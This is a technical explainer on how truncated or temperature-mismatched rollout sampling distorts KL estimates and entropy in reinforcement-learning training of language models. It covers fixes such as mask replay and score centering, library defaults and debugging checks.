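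Truncation also makes the estimate too high when the tail shrinks. If the policy's probabilities were 0.64, 0.32, 0.02 and 0.02, the top-2 average would be 0.065 nats, more than twice the true KL of 0.025. A penalty based on this estimate is therefore too large when the policy becomes more certain, and it turns into a reward when the policy becomes less certain. The same formula applies with k = 1 to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

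A temperature mismatch can also make the estimate negative. If the sampler, with distribution μ, draws only tokens to which both the policy π and the reference model π_ref give nonzero probability, the average log-ratio is KL(μ ‖ π_ref) − KL(μ ‖ π). This is negative whenever μ is closer to π_ref than to π. In the example, the average is −0.01 when the sampler uses temperature 0.5 without truncation and the trainer scores the tokens at temperature 1.

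Importance weights can correct the estimate for a stale batch, but not for a truncated one. The ratio π/μ is 0.66 for both A and B, so weighting by it only changes the average from −0.31 to −0.20. No other weights can fix the estimate, because the batch contains no information about C and D. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on asynchronous training, describes this as support mismatch, meaning that the sampler gives zero probability to tokens that the policy can still produce.

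### Why top-p limits the bonus and top-k hardly does

The KL term in the identity is at least zero, so the bonus can't exceed −log π(S) nats per token. Top-p sampling keeps at least a share p of the policy's probability, which limits the bonus to −log p. Top-k sampling guarantees a much smaller share. The k most probable tokens in a vocabulary of V must have at least k/V of the probability, so the limit is log(V/k).

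| Sampler | Largest average bonus per token, in nats | Over 200 tokens at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.2 points |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.051 | 1.0 points |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 0.22 | 4.5 points |
| Top-k, k = 50, vocabulary of 50,257 | 6.9 | 138 points |
| Top-k, k = 20, vocabulary of 150,000 | 8.9 | 178 points |

Even the small per-token limits can matter for long responses. At p = 0.95, the KL estimate for a reasoning model's 10,000-token response could be as low as −513 nats. With β at 0.001, that would add about half the reward for a correct answer.

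A policy can reach the top-k limit only if its distribution is almost flat, but it can get much of the way to that limit and still produce fluent rollouts. Suppose k = 50 and the vocabulary is GPT-2's, with 50,257 tokens. The policy gives a sensible next word a probability of 0.009 and the other 49 kept tokens a total of 0.001. It spreads the remaining 0.99 over the rest of the vocabulary, so each of those tokens falls just below the cutoff. The sampler then picks the sensible word 90% of the time. If the reference model gives the same 50 tokens 0.99 of its probability, in the same proportions, the bonus is 4.6 nats a token, or 92 points over 200 tokens at β = 0.1. With full sampling, 99% of what this policy wrote would be random tokens. A small update can also bring different tokens into S, because the least likely kept tokens are only about 3% more probable than the discarded ones.

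Combining top-k with top-p can remove the protection that top-p gives. Wang and colleagues applied top-k with k = 20 and then top-p with p = 0.95, an order they compare to that of vLLM, a widely used generation program. If top-p keeps 95% of the probability that remains after top-k, π(S) can be far below 0.95. The limit on the bonus is then −log 0.95 plus the limit for top-k.

Under these limits, even with k = 50 and a vocabulary of 260,000 tokens, top-k can't bring the average below −8.6 nats per token. To produce the KL of −5,530 in the forum report, responses would need to be about 650 tokens or longer, with an almost flat distribution at every position. Truncation alone can't explain that value for shorter responses.

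### Banned end tokens and forced padding

When a minimum length applies, S contains every token except the end-of-text token, so π(S) is 1 minus the policy's probability of ending the response. The estimate becomes negative if the policy moves enough probability onto the end-of-text token.

Suppose that after "The soup was", the reference model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.15, and the policy raises it to 0.90 and shrinks all the others in proportion. The other tokens have a total probability of 0.10 under the policy and 0.85 under the reference model, so each of them that is sampled has a log-ratio of log(0.10/0.85), or −2.14 nats. The true KL is 1.40 nats. Twenty such positions before the minimum length would add up to −43 nats, a bonus of 2.1 points at β = 0.05. The bonus keeps growing as the other tokens' total probability under the policy approaches zero, limited only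 by the computer's numerical precision.

Such a policy is likely to stop as soon as the ban ends, even mid-sentence. Without a minimum length, nine out of ten responses would be empty.

Removing the end-of-text token can make the KL estimate negative when the policy gives that token a very high probability. The TRL guide has this backwards, warning that the policy can give the token a very low probability and all the others very high ones. In that case π(S) is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to zero, which leaves only a KL term that can't be negative. In the soup example, removing the end-of-text token and scaling up the others gives +0.16 nats a token. Another version of the guide, quoted in the forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, has the correct direction.

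That version also covers padding, where a low probability really is the problem. Software that generates responses in batches fills the shorter ones with padding tokens to match the longest. These tokens are forced, so S contains only the padding token, and the average log-ratio is log π − log π_ref for that token. If the trainer fails to mask the padding, training can make this log-ratio more and more negative, without limit. Suppose the reference model gives the padding token a probability of 0.01 and the policy gives it 0.0001. Each padding token then contributes −4.6 nats, so a response that finishes 100 tokens early gets a bonus of 23 points at β = 0.05. Shorter responses contain more padding, so training also favours stopping early.

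Masking the padding can introduce another error when the padding token is also the end-of-text token, a setup that many developers use and that appears in the TRL guide's example settings. A mask that removes every copy of that token also removes the real end of the response. In the soup example, the policy that gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.90 has a true KL of 1.40 nats at that position. If the trainer leaves out the log-ratio whenever the response ends there, the estimate averages 0.10 × (−2.14), or −0.21 nats. The mask should therefore go by position and keep the first end-of-text token.

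OpenAI's 2019 code avoided all of these cases. Hugging Face found that it sampled a fixed number of tokens and continued past any end-of-text token, so it banned no tokens and its responses had no padding.

### How training could find the bonus

A large bonus doesn't guarantee that gradient updates lead to it. The trainer adjusts probabilities only through the tokens that the sampler drew. Wang and colleagues show that if every sampled token receives the same advantage c, the logits at that position move on average by

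η · c · (μ − π)

where η is the size of the step. With full sampling, μ equals π and the average movement is zero. In the four-token example, μ − π is about 0.23 for A, 0.11 for B and −0.17 for each of C and D. A positive advantage therefore moves probability into S, and a negative one moves it out.

A and B have the same log-ratio, so every sampled token has the same weight in the gradient of the penalty. A positive weight makes a token less likely.

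| Estimator and placement | Weight on each sampled token | Effect on C and D |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −0.31 | Shrinks them, unless a baseline cancels the bonus |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | Grows them |
| k2 in the loss | −0.31 | Shrinks them |
| k3 in the loss | −0.36 | Shrinks them |
| k3 in the reward | 0.05 | Grows them, unless a baseline cancels the penalty |

With k1 in the reward, A and B receive the bonus and become more probable. The update therefore works against the exploit at the position where the bonus arises, or does nothing if the trainer subtracts a baseline that already includes the bonus. In both cases, k1 in the reward does not push probability out of S at that position.

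Training can still reinforce the exploit through the choice of earlier tokens. Suppose two openings are equally good, but the policy has a heavy tail after only one of them. Over the next 200 tokens, the opening that leads to the heavy tail gets 6.2 extra points, so training makes it more common. The policy then reaches contexts where the KL estimate is wrong more often. But reinforcing those responses also makes their sampled tokens more likely, which shrinks the tail and reduces the bonus.

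For the exploit to last, something else must keep the tails heavy. Low-scoring responses could plausibly do this, because their tokens receive negative advantages, which move probability out of S. Wang and colleagues observed the resulting upward drift in entropy in training without a KL term. A correct KL penalty would resist the drift, since C and D have positive log-ratios, but a truncated sampler never draws them. Weights shared between contexts could also help the exploit spread, though nobody seems to have measured how much. The TRL guide says that exploiting the flaw is usually easier than learning the task, but I am less confident of this because the route is so indirect.

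Putting k1 in the loss can directly drive the KL estimate negative, because it acts like a constant advantage of −β on every sampled token. With full sampling, this adds only the noise that Tang and Munos describe, but with truncation it lowers the probability of A and B and raises that of C and D at every step. This happens even when the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model, because the truncated sampler already differs from both.

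The leak also speeds up. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified model of top-k sampling in which all the kept tokens share one probability and all the discarded tokens share another. If x is the total probability outside S, a constant negative advantage makes x grow at a rate proportional to x²(1 − x), so it grows about eight times as fast at 34% as at 10%. The logged k1 value keeps falling as x grows, so the penalty seems to be working.

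### Why a nonnegative estimate is not a cure

Switching to k3 removes the bonus. In the four-token example, r is 0.60/0.44, or 1.36, for both A and B, so k3 is 1.36 − 1 − 0.31, or 0.05 nats per token. Over 200 tokens at β = 0.1, the bonus of 6.2 points becomes a penalty of 1.1 points, which is still only about a quarter of the correct penalty.

The error can be much larger, because k3 depends only on the tokens in S. Suppose A and B are unchanged, but the policy puts the other 0.34 on ten garbled tokens to which the reference model gives a combined probability of one in a million. The sampler still keeps A and B, and k3 is still 0.05 nats, but the true KL is 4.1 nats. As a loss term, k3 moves probability back to S when the policy gives S less than the reference model does. It can therefore limit the size of the tail, but its value is the same whether the tail contains unusual words or gibberish.

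k3 is a worse choice when the estimate goes into the reward, as it does in Hugging Face's PPO trainer, which offers k3 as an alternative to k1. Unless a baseline cancels it, the small penalty on A and B makes them rarer, which increases the penalty, as happened with the rare word in the earlier example. A user who switches to k3 to avoid negative values could therefore make the tail grow.

Squaring the log-ratio has the same drawback. *DMoERM* (2024), a paper on reward models, replaced k1 in the PPO reward with half the squared log-ratio because k1 is noisy and can be negative. Its formula uses the log-ratio of the whole response, so the −62 nats in the 200-token example become a penalty of about 1,900 nats, the same as for a log-ratio of +62. Training would then make an already rare response even rarer. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) criticizes choosing a formula for how well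 it estimates the KL when training uses its gradient.

Clipping negative log-ratios at zero is no better. With the top-2 sampler, it makes the estimate zero, so the policy gets no penalty for making C and D more likely. With full sampling, the unclipped estimate was correct, but the clipped average in this example is 0.42 nats, twice the true KL, because the negative values for A and B no longer offset the positive ones for C and D. Clipping also distorts the gradient, because it removes the negative log-ratios in the reward that push a token's probability back up after the policy has made it too rare.

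Clipping the total for each response at zero would leave most correct estimates unchanged, but the negative bias from truncated sampling could still cancel real penalties. Two hundred positions like the one in the example would offset 62 nats, enough to cancel the penalty for nine garbled tokens that each have probability 0.1 under the policy and 0.0001 under the reference model.

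## Choosing the rollout sampler and correcting the trainer

Developers can keep the sampler and the trainer consistent either by sampling rollouts from the policy's full distribution, at temperature 1 and without truncation, or by truncating and having the trainer compute its log-probabilities from the same truncated distribution. Truncating the rollouts without changing the trainer does harm even in a recipe with no KL term, because the mismatch also distorts the updates from the reward.

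### What full sampling costs

Full sampling is the simpler choice. *Stale but Stable* used it, with temperature and top-p set to 1 and top-k switched off, and the KL between the trainer and the rollout software stayed around 0.001. The remaining gap came from out-of-date weights and numerical differences between the two programs.

The disadvantage is that the policy sometimes draws very unlikely tokens. In one test by Wang and colleagues, a truncated sampler kept 99% of the policy's probability on average. Full sampling from the same policy would therefore draw about 100 tokens of a 10,000-token response from the remaining 1%. Most of these are harmless, such as unusual synonyms, but a few may be stray characters or words in another language.

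GRPO gives each of these tokens the same credit as the rest of the response. Sampling a token with probability π changes its logit by an amount proportional to 1 − π, so the change is about 100 times as large for a token with a probability of 0.0001 as for one with a probability of 0.99. If the token makes no difference to the answer, the increases and decreases cancel over many samples. But a rare token may be sampled only once or twice in a whole run, and if the response happens to be correct, training makes the stray token more likely.

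When Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, foreign-language tokens began to appear in the model's reasoning as responses grew longer. They coincided with spikes in the divergence between the trainer's and the sampler's log-probabilities, which eventually destabilized training. The team added a reward for staying in English, and found that top-p sampling was about as effective as the reward at preventing single, improbable foreign tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* similarly explains that truncated sampling keeps extremely improbable tokens from becoming training targets.

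Truncation can't prevent a language switch that training has already made likely, because the foreign words are then among the top tokens. A language reward is still useful in that case.

### Mask replay, step by step

At every position, the sampler stores the set S of tokens that it was allowed to draw, along with the token it drew. When the trainer scores the rollout, it computes the policy's logits as usual, sets the logits of all tokens outside S to minus infinity, and only then converts them to probabilities. The excluded tokens get a probability of zero and the others scale up to add to 1. The log-probability of the sampled token y becomes

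log π_S(y) = log π(y) − log π(S)

In the four-token example from the previous section, the policy gave A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.44, 0.22, 0.17 and 0.17, and the top-2 sampler kept A and B. With the mask, the trainer gives A a probability of 0.67 and B 0.33, as the sampler did. If the weights have changed since generation, the trainer applies the old mask to the new logits, so the importance ratio compares two distributions over the same tokens.

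Both probabilities in that ratio have to be computed after truncation. According to Wang and colleagues, vLLM by default returns log-probabilities from before truncation. Dividing A's masked probability of 0.67 by its unmasked probability of 0.44 gives a ratio of 1.52, even though the weights haven't changed. PPO with the common clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 would then ignore that token in every successful response.

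A mask with one bit for each token in a vocabulary of 150,000 takes about 19 kilobytes per position, or 2.4 gigabytes for a response of 128,000 tokens, the longest that Microsoft AI allowed. A list of the allowed tokens is much smaller when S is small. Twenty token IDs of four bytes each take 80 bytes per position, or about 10 megabytes for the same response. Top-p sets are small where the policy's probability is concentrated on a few tokens but can be very large where it is spread out, and they grow as p approaches 1. Microsoft AI found that a larger p helped exploration but increased the overhead of transferring the masks, and chose 0.97.

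The trainer can also recompute S from its own logits. NVIDIA's training library, NeMo-RL, has a function for this that applies vLLM's top-k and top-p filter in chunks to save memory. Wang and colleagues also recomputed S. For about 0.06% of tokens, small numerical differences put the sampled token outside the recomputed set, where its log-probability would be minus infinity, so they added the token back to the set. Recomputing is reasonable for fresh rollouts, but after several updates on the same batch, the new set may differ from the one the sampler used, so a stored mask is safer.

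Microsoft AI reports that without replaying the mask, training could diverge within a few steps, and that replaying it substantially reduced the divergence between the two policies. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that top-p sampling with the stored mask preserved language consistency during training. It gives no figures, and the training also included a language-consistency reward for reasoning and agent tasks, so readers cannot tell how much the sampler contributed.

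### The KL estimate with a mask

The mask removes the log π(S) term from the average log-ratio, leaving KL(μ ‖ π_ref), which can't be negative. In the four-token example, the estimate rises from −0.31 to 0.11 nats.

I would leave the reference model unmasked. Masking it in the same way as the policy would keep the average log-ratio nonnegative but remove much of the protection against gibberish. Suppose the policy gives a garbled token a probability of 0.96 and the reference model gives it 0.0001. With p at 0.95, S contains only that token. If both models are masked, both give it a probability of 1, so the log-ratio is zero and the gibberish gets no penalty. If only the policy is masked, the log-ratio is 9.2 nats.

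A small drawback is that a policy identical to the reference model no longer has a KL of zero, because truncation alone makes the sampler differ from the reference. Top-p sampling adds at most −log p per token, or 0.03 nats at p = 0.97. This extra KL doesn't affect the token-level gradient, but if the KL estimate is part of the reward, it slightly favours shorter responses and text in which the sampler discards less probability.

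k3 also can't be used with an unmasked reference. Its correction works only if r, the ratio π_ref/π, averages 1 over sampled tokens, but the average is now only the reference model's total probability for S. In the example, r is 0.9 for both A and B, so k3 gives 0.005 nats instead of 0.11. k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss still have the right gradient for the truncated distribution.

The KL of 0.11 nats is for the text that the truncated sampler produces. The full policy still has a KL of 0.21 nats, because it puts a third of its probability on C and D. Changing the logit of C or D has no effect on log π_S, so neither the reward nor the penalty trains those logits at that position. They change only because all positions share the same weights.

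The finished model should therefore use the same truncation as the rollouts, or a stricter one. With p at 0.97, up to 3% of the probability at each position was outside the mask, so sampling without truncation could put as many as 30 unchecked tokens into a 1,000-token answer. Top-k sets no comparable limit. Developers who release a model's weights can't control how other people sample from it, so they should read some responses sampled without truncation before release.

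### Why a constant shift changes the entropy

When the sampler doesn't match the policy, adding a constant c to every advantage moves the policy towards the sampler if c is positive and away from it if c is negative. Wang and colleagues' main result is a theorem about how this affects entropy.

A sampler is called sharper than the policy if μ/π, the ratio of the sampler's probability for a token to the policy's, never decreases as the policy's probability increases. Top-k, top-p, min-p and temperatures below 1 are all sharper. Min-p drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. For every sharper sampler, a positive shift lowers the policy's entropy and a negative shift raises it. For a flatter sampler, such as one with a temperature above 1, these effects are reversed. If truncation follows a temperature above 1, a shift of either sign can raise or lower the entropy.

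The proof starts from how one update changes the entropy H at a single position. To first order in the step size η, the average change is

ΔH = −η · c · δ

δ = E_μ[u] − E_π[u], with u_v = π_v · (log π_v + H)

The quantity u is positive for tokens whose probability is above e^(−H), and raising the logit of such a token lowers the entropy. A sharper sampler draws these tokens more often than the policy would, so δ is positive. In the four-token example, H is 1.30 nats and only A has a positive u. The gap δ is 0.07, so a step of size 0.1 with c = −1 raises the entropy by about 0.007 nats. The change is small, but training repeats it at thousands of positions in every batch.

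GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, but a constant shift can still come from differences in response length. When every token has equal weight in the loss, a long response counts for more than a short one. Suppose a group has two correct responses of 100 tokens each, a wrong one of 100 tokens, and one that reaches a 500-token limit without an answer. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantages are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Their average over tokens is −0.25, which makes entropy rise when the sampler is truncated.

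Many recipes leave unfinished responses out of the loss but still include them in the group's average reward. The three remaining responses then have an average advantage of +0.17 per token, and the entropy falls. This choice therefore determines which way the policy drifts, although it would hardly matter under full sampling.

Lengths aren't the only cause. Failed responses tend to pass through positions where the policy is less certain and truncation discards more. Their negative advantages then fall where the gap δ is larger, which raises the entropy even when the token-weighted average advantage is zero.

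### The 2B experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on mathematics problems with Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. Each step used 16 groups of 8 responses. Each response was limited to 2,048 tokens, and about 30% reached that limit. The truncated sampler was again top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95. Neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus kept the entropy steady.

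They compared two ways of handling unfinished responses, counting them as failures and leaving them out of the loss. The table gives the average change in entropy per step over 15 steps, in thousandths of a nat.

| Sampler and trainer | Counted as failures | Left out of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated sampler, ordinary trainer | +11.9 | −9.4 |
| Full sampling | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Truncated sampler, trainer renormalized over S | −0.7 | +0.1 |

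The third row shows that truncation does no harm here unless the trainer leaves it out. The sampler still truncates in that row, but the drift almost disappears because the trainer uses the same distribution.

In longer runs with the ordinary trainer, counting unfinished responses as failures made accuracy collapse. Accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% by step 25 and to zero by step 50 in all three runs. Entropy started at 0.3 nats, passed 0.5 at step 17, and was between 4.4 and 5.5 by step 50, equivalent to choosing among 85 to 250 equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues did not measure readability, but a policy this uncertain is unlikely to write readable text, even when the sampler keeps only its top 20 tokens. Runs with a renormalized trainer reached 69% accuracy after 100 steps.

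Setting the token-weighted average advantage to zero delayed the collapse by only 17 or 18 steps. Because the drift speeds up as the tail grows, the smaller effect from uncertain positions eventually dominated. The same rule did much better with top-p alone. Entropy peaked at 1.4 to 1.7 nats and then fell, and accuracy after 100 steps was 57% and 64% in the two runs, compared with 13% to 37% when top-k was applied first. This is consistent with top-p limiting how much probability is discarded.

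Adjusting the advantages can work if the adjustment cancels the estimated entropy drift at every step. Two versions reached 68.7% and 70.4% after 100 steps. But computing the adjustment requires the same logits as renormalization, so it is mainly useful when developers can change the advantages but not the trainer's log-probabilities.

### The 9B experiments

The larger experiment tested whether correcting the trainer improves the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model. All runs started from step 20 of an earlier run with truncated rollouts and no correction, when accuracy on 300 held-out problems was 78.7%. Each run then trained for 10 more steps, with 32 groups of 8 responses per step and up to 8,192 tokens per response. Each setup had four runs with different random seeds.

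Without a correction, accuracy fell to 75.3%. Renormalizing the trainer raised it to 84.2%, a gain of 8.8 points before rounding (95% interval 2.6 to 15.1). Full sampling reached 84.0%. The two consistent setups were about equally accurate, so the choice between them depends on whether stray tokens are a problem and whether the software supports masks.

A run that used the correction from the start would probably gain less than the 8.8 points. The starting model had already been trained for 20 steps without the correction, and some of the improvement may be recovery from damage done in those steps. The evaluation used the truncated sampler for every model, so it doesn't show how any of them would do with full sampling.

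The size of the effect varies between models. When Wang and colleagues repeated the short experiment with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from a different family, the entropy moved in the predicted directions but only about an eighth as far. A stable run with a mismatched sampler on one model is therefore weak evidence that the same settings are safe for another.

### Why importance ratios don't help

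The importance ratios in PPO and GRPO can't correct the update for truncation, just as they can't correct the KL estimate, because π/μ equals π(S) for every token in S. Weighting by this ratio multiplies the drift at each position by π(S) without changing its direction. In the four-token example, 66% of the drift would remain. In the 2B runs, where π(S) averaged 99%, nearly all of it should remain, and Wang and colleagues measured 98%.

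Clipping made no useful difference. The drift per batch was seven times as large with four clipped updates per batch instead of one. If the software supplies log-probabilities from before truncation, the ratio starts at exactly 1, so it corrects nothing.

TRL's developers published a test that supports the same conclusion. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps, once with each setup. Final entropy was 3.63 nats with top-p 0.95 and top-k 512, even though the trainer used importance ratios against the truncated distribution. It was 0.69 nats with top-p at 1 and 0.54 nats with a renormalized trainer.

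### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, propose a correction for any difference between sampler and trainer. The score of a token is ∇log π, the direction that makes it more likely. Scores no longer average zero under a mismatched sampler, so even a constant reward of 1, which contains no information, changes the policy. Score centering subtracts the average score under the sampler:

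centred score of y = ∇log π(y) − Σ_v μ(v) · ∇log π(v)

The four-token example shows the effect on the logits when the sampler draws A:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 0.56 | −0.22 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Average score under the sampler | 0.23 | 0.11 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Centred score | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The centred score shifts probability from B to A and leaves the tail alone. Wang and colleagues prove that for truncated sampling the centred score is exactly the gradient of log π_S, so score centering and mask replay give the same update on fresh rollouts. They differ on stale rollouts because score centering uses the sampler's probabilities from when the rollout was generated, while mask replay applies the mask to the current policy.

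Marek and Ryabinin explain why such small differences can ruin a run even though supervised training on another model's text is stable. The drift pulls the policy towards the sampler when the expected reward is positive. With a fixed teacher, the pull would eventually stop because the student would catch up. But the sampler is a distorted copy of the policy and receives the new weights after each update, so it moves whenever the policy does. Subtracting the group's average reward shrinks the drift but doesn't remove it, because the expected advantage is still positive after a promising opening and negative after a mistake.

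Storing the sampler's full distribution would take about 608 kilobytes per token, or 20 terabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin therefore store only the 128 largest log-probabilities and use the trainer's rescaled distribution for the rest. This changed the running time by less than 1%. For top-k sampling with k = 20, the stored list covers all of S, so the correction is exact. The log-probabilities must be recorded after truncation. If they are recorded before it, the sampler seems to match the policy and the correction is close to zero.

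Their experiments covered samplers with low-precision numbers, stale weights or artificial noise, and none used top-k or top-p. On a 30-billion-parameter model with the most severe loss of precision, training accuracy reached 30% with score centering and 12% with importance ratios capped at 2, while every other method ended below 5%. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, combining score centering with importance ratios worked best. These results support the general account of drift, but the evidence that the correction works for truncation comes from the proof of equivalence and the renormalized runs by Wang and colleagues.

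Score centering corrects the gradient but not the KL estimate. If the trainer still computes log-ratios from the full policy, the average for A and B remains −0.31 nats. With k1 in the reward, this negative average acts as a bonus and can still reinforce the earlier tokens that led to the position, so a recipe that combines score centering with a KL penalty should also use log π_S in the log-ratio.

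### Matching the temperature

When rollouts use a temperature T other than 1, the trainer has to divide the policy's logits by T before computing log-probabilities, so that its distribution matches the sampler's. In the 2B experiments, sampling at temperature 0.7 with the trainer at 1 produced a larger drift than truncation did, and dividing the logits in the trainer cut that drift to 2% of its size. Sampling at 1.2 reversed the drift, as the theorem predicts. Counting unfinished responses as failures lowered the entropy, and leaving them out raised it.

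Temperature, unlike truncation, should be applied to the reference model as well as the policy. Suppose the reference model's probabilities for A to D are 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, and the policy is an exact copy. At T = 0.5, the policy's probabilities become 0.79, 0.20, 0.005 and 0.005. Its KL from an unadjusted reference model is then 0.11 nats before it has learned anything, and the penalty pushes it to flatten its distribution until the lower temperature no longer has any effect. Dividing both models' logits by T, as Ziegler and colleagues did, gives a KL of zero. This scaling can't hide a garbled token, as masking the reference can, because no token's probability becomes zero.

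Importance ratios are more useful for a temperature mismatch than for truncation, because a sampler at a different temperature can still draw every token. Exact ratios therefore remove the drift, although clipping them brings part of it back. Dividing the trainer's logits by the sampling temperature T is simpler and adds no noise. If a recipe uses both temperature and truncation, the trainer should divide by T first and then apply the stored mask, because temperature changes which tokens top-p keeps.

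### What training libraries do by default

Wang and colleagues read the source code of 19 trainers in 18 frameworks. The table gives a selection as of October 2026.

| Trainer | Default temperature, top-p, top-k | Divides logits by the temperature | Correction for truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, GRPO trainer | 1, 1, off | Yes | None |
| TRL, asynchronous GRPO trainer | 1, 1, off | Yes | Mask replay, automatic |
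| verl | 1, 1, off | Yes | Score centering, off by default |
| torchtitan | 0.8, truncation not allowed | Yes | Not needed |
| NeMo-RL | 1, 1, off | Yes | Recomputes S, automatic |
| slime | 1, 1, off | Yes | Mask replay, for top-p only |
| OpenRLHF | 1, 1, off | Yes | None |
| ROLL | 0.95, 0.7, 50 | No | None |
| Megatron-LM RL | 1, off, inherited | No | None |

Most defaults are safe, but changing them can cause problems. In TRL, for example, the same top-p setting is harmless in the asynchronous trainer but goes uncorrected in the ordinary one. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for the ordinary trainer, confirms the default values and describes an importance-sampling correction that is on by default with vLLM. That correction is for numerical differences between vLLM and the trainer and doesn't fix truncation. The documentation also describes a separate dictionary of generation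 settings that overrides the main ones, so developers should check both.

PyTorch's torchtitan is the most cautious. In October 2026 it began dividing the logits by the temperature and also began rejecting any top-p below 1 until its trainer supports truncated sampling. Megatron-LM is the easiest to get wrong, because its client doesn't send a top-k value and the server fills one in from the model's own configuration file. For Qwen3 that value is 20, so a run can use truncated sampling without the user requesting it.

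The survey also covered 123 technical reports and public recipes. Wang and colleagues set aside 18 that they had collected because of truncating defaults. Of the remaining 105, 55 disclosed their training sampler. Among these, 46 used full sampling or a matched temperature, 2 truncated with a correction, 5 truncated without one, and 2 used a temperature that the trainer didn't account for. The 7 uncorrected recipes are 13% of the 55. The other 50, including most reports on large models, didn't disclose the sampler, so we can't infer from this figure how common the problem is in commercial training.

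Some of those reports publish settings such as top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 for evaluation, and copying these into a training configuration can easily create the mismatch. Copying old examples can also create it, because recipes for TRL 0.16 and 0.17 and some notebooks for Unsloth, another training library, truncated the rollouts.

### Recommended settings

Full sampling at temperature 1 is the best starting point, because it needs no correction and matched the renormalized trainer's accuracy at 9B. If stray tokens become a problem, top-p with mask replay is better than top-k, because it limits how much of the distribution goes untrained.

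| Rollout sampler | Policy log-probabilities in the trainer | Reference model in the KL estimate | Sampling after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | Full distribution | Full distribution | Any usual setting |
| Temperature T, no truncation | Logits divided by T | Logits divided by T | Temperature T or lower |
| Top-p, about 0.95 to 0.97 | Stored mask, then renormalized | Unmasked, with k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss | The same p or lower |
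| Top-k, with or without top-p | Stored mask, then renormalized | Unmasked, with k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss | The same truncation or stricter |
| Temperature T with truncation | Logits divided by T, then the stored mask | Logits divided by T, unmasked | The same temperature and truncation |
| Minimum length | End-of-text token masked until the minimum | Unmasked, with k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss | The same minimum length |
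| Truncation that the trainer can't reproduce | Switch the truncation off | Full distribution | Any usual setting |

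## Checking that the logged KL can be trusted

A logged KL can be wrong for a whole run without anything crashing. RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* lists wrong masks, stale caches and shape mismatches as the hardest bugs in this kind of training because they raise no errors. The best time to look for them is before the first update, when the correct KL is known.

### The step-zero test

Before the first update, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio should be zero. To run the test, generate a batch with full sampling and have the trainer score it with both models. Look at the individual values as well as the average, since positive and negative errors can cancel. A debugging guide in vLLM's documentation expects the two sets of log-probabilities to be exactly equal. Small differences usually come from non-deterministic kernels, low-level routines whose results vary slightly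 between runs. Other faults leave different patterns:

| Fault | Log-ratios at step zero | Test to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout left on | Random, and different on every pass | Score the batch twice with the same model |
| Temperature applied to one model only | Opposite signs for likely and unlikely tokens | Set the temperature to 1 everywhere |
| Wrong attention mask or position numbers in one model | Nonzero only in sequences that contain padding | Score one of those sequences without padding |
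| Different numerical precision | Small, with both signs | Compute both models in 32-bit precision |
| Different weights loaded | Large almost everywhere | Compare the two sets of weights |

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, Hugging Face disabled dropout because it makes log-probabilities impossible to reproduce. With dropout on, the KL is unreliable, and PPO's importance ratios differ from 1 before the policy has changed.

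Precision matters more for unlikely tokens. The 16-bit format bfloat16 can store a log-probability near −10 only to the nearest 0.06, so rounding only one model's values can change the log-ratio by up to 0.03.

The sign of the average log-ratio shows which model the trainer is scoring wrongly, provided the other model's distribution matches the sampler's. In the previous section's example, where the sampling temperature is 0.5, the average is +0.11 nats if the trainer divides only the policy's logits by 0.5, and −0.11 nats if it divides only the reference model's.

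If the trainer divides neither model's logits by the sampling temperature, every log-ratio is zero and the test passes, although the trainer's distribution doesn't match the sampler's. Two further checks catch errors that affect both models equally. The first compares the trainer's log-probabilities with those the sampler recorded. The second averages the negative log-probability of the sampled tokens. With full sampling, this average should equal the policy's entropy, apart from noise. If the entropy is 0.3 nats and the average is 5, the trainer is probably scoring the tokens with the wrong weights or at the wrong positions.

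Reading the first batch of responses also helps. A debugging guide from redai-infra treats garbled text at the first step as a sign that the generation program failed to load or receive the weights. If the first responses are normal and later ones deteriorate, the training itself has diverged.

Mask replay with an unmasked reference model gives a small positive KL at step zero, as the previous section explained, so developers should switch truncation off for this test. They should repeat the test whenever they replace the reference with a copy of the current policy.

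### Padding and end-of-text tokens

The step-zero test can't show whether the KL includes padding, because two identical models also agree on padding tokens. You can check this by temporarily using a different checkpoint as the reference. You can then add up the log-ratios of a few responses by hand, from the first response token to the first end-of-text token, and compare the totals with the logged KL.

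Hugging Face's summarization code samples 53 tokens for every response, even if an end-of-text token comes up earlier, and then replaces everything after that token with padding. If a response ends at token 30, the last 23 positions contain padding instead of the tokens that were sampled. Including those positions corrupts the KL, but the end-of-text token belongs in it because the policy sampled that token.

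Hugging Face also advises against using the end-of-text token as padding. If the two are the same, masking the padding during supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also hides the real end of every example, so the model doesn't learn to stop. This model later becomes the reference. Suppose it gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.001 where a summary should end, and the policy learns to give it 0.5. The change is sensible, but its log-ratio is 6.2 nats, so at a β of 0.05 the KL penalty lowers the reward by 0.31 points.

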